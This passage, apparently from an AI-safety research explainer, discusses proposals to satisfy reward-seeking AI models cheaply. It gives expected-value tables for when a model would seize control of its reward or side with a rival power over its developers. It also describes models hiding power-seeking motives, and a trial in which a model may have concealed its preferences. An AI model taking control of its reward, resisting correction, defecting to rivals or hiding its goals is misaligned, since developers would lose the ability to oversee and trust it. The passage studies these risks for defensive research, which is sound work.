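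The earlier tampering calculation shows why this might help. An on-episode seeker that earned an average of 0.7 points honestly would accept up to a 30% risk of getting caught. If developers raised that average to 0.98 points, it would accept at most a 2% risk. The same limits apply to a beyond-episode seeker deciding whether to take control of all its later scores, as long as doing so wouldn't increase the number of episodes.

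A small trial shows how hard it can be to learn what a model wants. Redwood gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a draft of the proposal and asked it to choose between a donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one run it reluctantly chose the donation, but by mistake the donation was at least as good as the gamble, so the choice revealed little. In another run it refused to choose and denied having such preferences. It may have been telling the truth or thought that admitting them would look bad.

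### Is reward across many episodes still cheap?

The method for finding the right payment assumes that each task can satisfy the model separately, which suits an on-episode seeker. For a beyond-episode seeker, every payment adds to the same total, so its response to one offer may depend on what it has already received and what it expects later. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* warns that such models might be harder to satisfy with resources people are willing to give up.

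How much reward it would take to satisfy the model depends largely on whether additional reward eventually stops mattering to it. Suppose the model sees a one-in-a-million chance of taking control and receiving maximum reward on a trillion episodes. The table shows how much guaranteed reward it would value as highly as that chance.

| How the model values its total reward | Equivalent sure payment |
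|---|---|
| Every point counts equally | 1,000,000 full marks |
| Value grows with the square root of the total | 1 full mark |
| Nothing beyond 1,000 full marks counts | 0.001 full marks |

Very little reward would satisfy a model that places a bounded value on its total reward. A model that values every point equally may still accept a deal while its chances of taking control are tiny, but the reward needed rises with those chances. At a one-in-a-thousand chance, the deal would have to offer a billion perfect scores. High scores on its ordinary work wouldn't be enough either. If taking control would let it run 100 times as many episodes, it would accept up to a 99% risk of failure even if it already averaged 0.98 on that work.

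Developers might therefore try to shape how a model values large totals. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value extra resources less the more they have, so that they would prefer a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100. If value is the square root of the dollar amount, the sure $40 is worth about 6.3 and the gamble is worth 5 on average. The proposal concerns resources in general, and a model might learn to be cautious about money but not about reward.

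A model that looks years ahead also needs to trust the company's future leaders. The earlier calculation showed that even a 1% yearly risk that they stop providing the promised reward adds up over a century. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* points out that companies can't come close to guaranteeing long-term promises, because they may not have the power to keep them. *Making deals with early schemers* suggests putting the money in a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, so the AI mainly has to trust the trustees rather than the company. Trustees could fund computing time for a reward-seeker, but they would have little control over how a company scores its models.

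Developers could also give the model its reward immediately and irrevocably. If the model counts episodes and doesn't care when they happen, developers could run a million trivial ones in a sealed cluster within days. This suits an honest test, because the developers then retire the model. If they want to keep using it, they would have to hold some reward back, since a model that has already received everything it wants would have no further reward to lose by misbehaving. The model would then have to trust them to deliver the rest. Early reward also wouldn't satisfy a model that wants to score well on real work in ten years' time.

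### Drawbacks

A satisfied model may work less hard. If reward keeps it trying after its code has failed the tests ten times, it may give up sooner when most of the reward is guaranteed. Redwood Research thinks some loss of usefulness is likely by default but that a little extra training might fix it. That training could also make the model care less about losing its guaranteed reward, or make it want more than developers can easily give.

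A pure reward-seeker should keep working for the bonus, however small. Redwood therefore suggests that a large drop in effort would be partly reassuring, since a model that doesn't pursue reward in this unfamiliar situation may not pursue it by taking over either. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that seeks reward beyond the episode but wants only a limited total. Such a model may stop working because it expects to reach its limit anyway, and it could still resist anyone who threatened to take that reward away.

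Satisfying a model's desire for reward also gives its other motives more influence. If a model is 90% reward-seeker and 10% power-seeker, Redwood expects it to act roughly like a pure power-seeker once it has all the reward it wants, although it would still fear getting caught. If the other 10% is a wish to help, the same reward could make its safety research much better. Developers would need to know which of these motives the model has, and a power-seeker would have a strong incentive to hide its own.

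Redwood doesn't expect the proposal to work indefinitely. A model that is almost certain it can take control may rely on its own power rather than on any promise. The proposal also works less well if developers keep training the model on its everyday work, because they then need reward to correct its behaviour and can't give it out as freely.

### Rewards from whoever holds power later

Developers may not be the only ones who can reward a model. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (Mallen, 2026) examines the earlier example of a rival country or a future AI that promises to reward a model later. Whoever gained power would not need to contact the model beforehand, because the model could work out what they would want. Redwood Research considers this plausible but quite uncertain. It expects whoever ends up in power to spend at least some resources on such rewards, because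 they would require so few.

A beyond-episode seeker is an obvious target for a rival's offers because it already values later reward. Suppose it estimates that its developers have a 90% chance of staying in control and a rival has a 10% chance of taking over, and that its own choice hardly affects these odds. It expects 500 full marks if it stays loyal and the developers win, or 10,000 if it helps the rival and the rival wins.

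| How the model values reward | Value of staying loyal | Value of helping the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Every point counts equally | 450 | 1,000 |
| Nothing beyond 1,000 full marks counts | 450 | 100 |

The model that values every point equally helps the rival, even though the rival will probably lose. To prevent this, its developers would have to promise it more than 1,111 full marks, and it might then imagine a rival who would offer more. The model that places no value on points beyond 1,000 full marks stays loyal as long as its developers can match that amount, because no rival can offer it anything worth more and the developers are more likely to win.

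Distant incentives could also influence a model that cares only about reward in the current episode, because its score could be edited later. More speculatively, a future AI could simulate the model's present situation many times and reward the copies that help the future AI. A model that can't tell whether it is one of those copies might then help.

One objection is that a winner has no obvious reason to reward a model that has already helped it. *Making deals with early schemers* considers rewards from later AIs generally less promising than deals with humans, because an early AI can't reach an agreement with a successor that doesn't exist yet. The reward would take few of the winner's resources, which weakens the objection, but the winner may not give up even a small amount for nothing in return. Future humans or AIs might also reward early models out of kindness, whatever those models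 had done. The *Taxonomy* notes that this would leave developers less to bargain with. It would also give a model no reason to help a rival.

Developers could respond by making their own continued control attractive to the model, which is another reason to satisfy preferences that are easy to satisfy. They could also try to make the model believe that rivals are unlikely to win, but a false belief about this could lead it to give bad strategic advice. Redwood's more unusual proposal is to train several copies in situations that look identical, with reward functions designed by different people, and deploy only the copy that the developers rewarded. The aim is a model that responds only to its developers' incentives. If the model seeks reward beyond the episode, the training would also have to cover promises of reward long after the episode, which developers can't easily reproduce. Redwood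 suggests starting with model organisms, to see whether reward-seeking models think about who will control their reward later.
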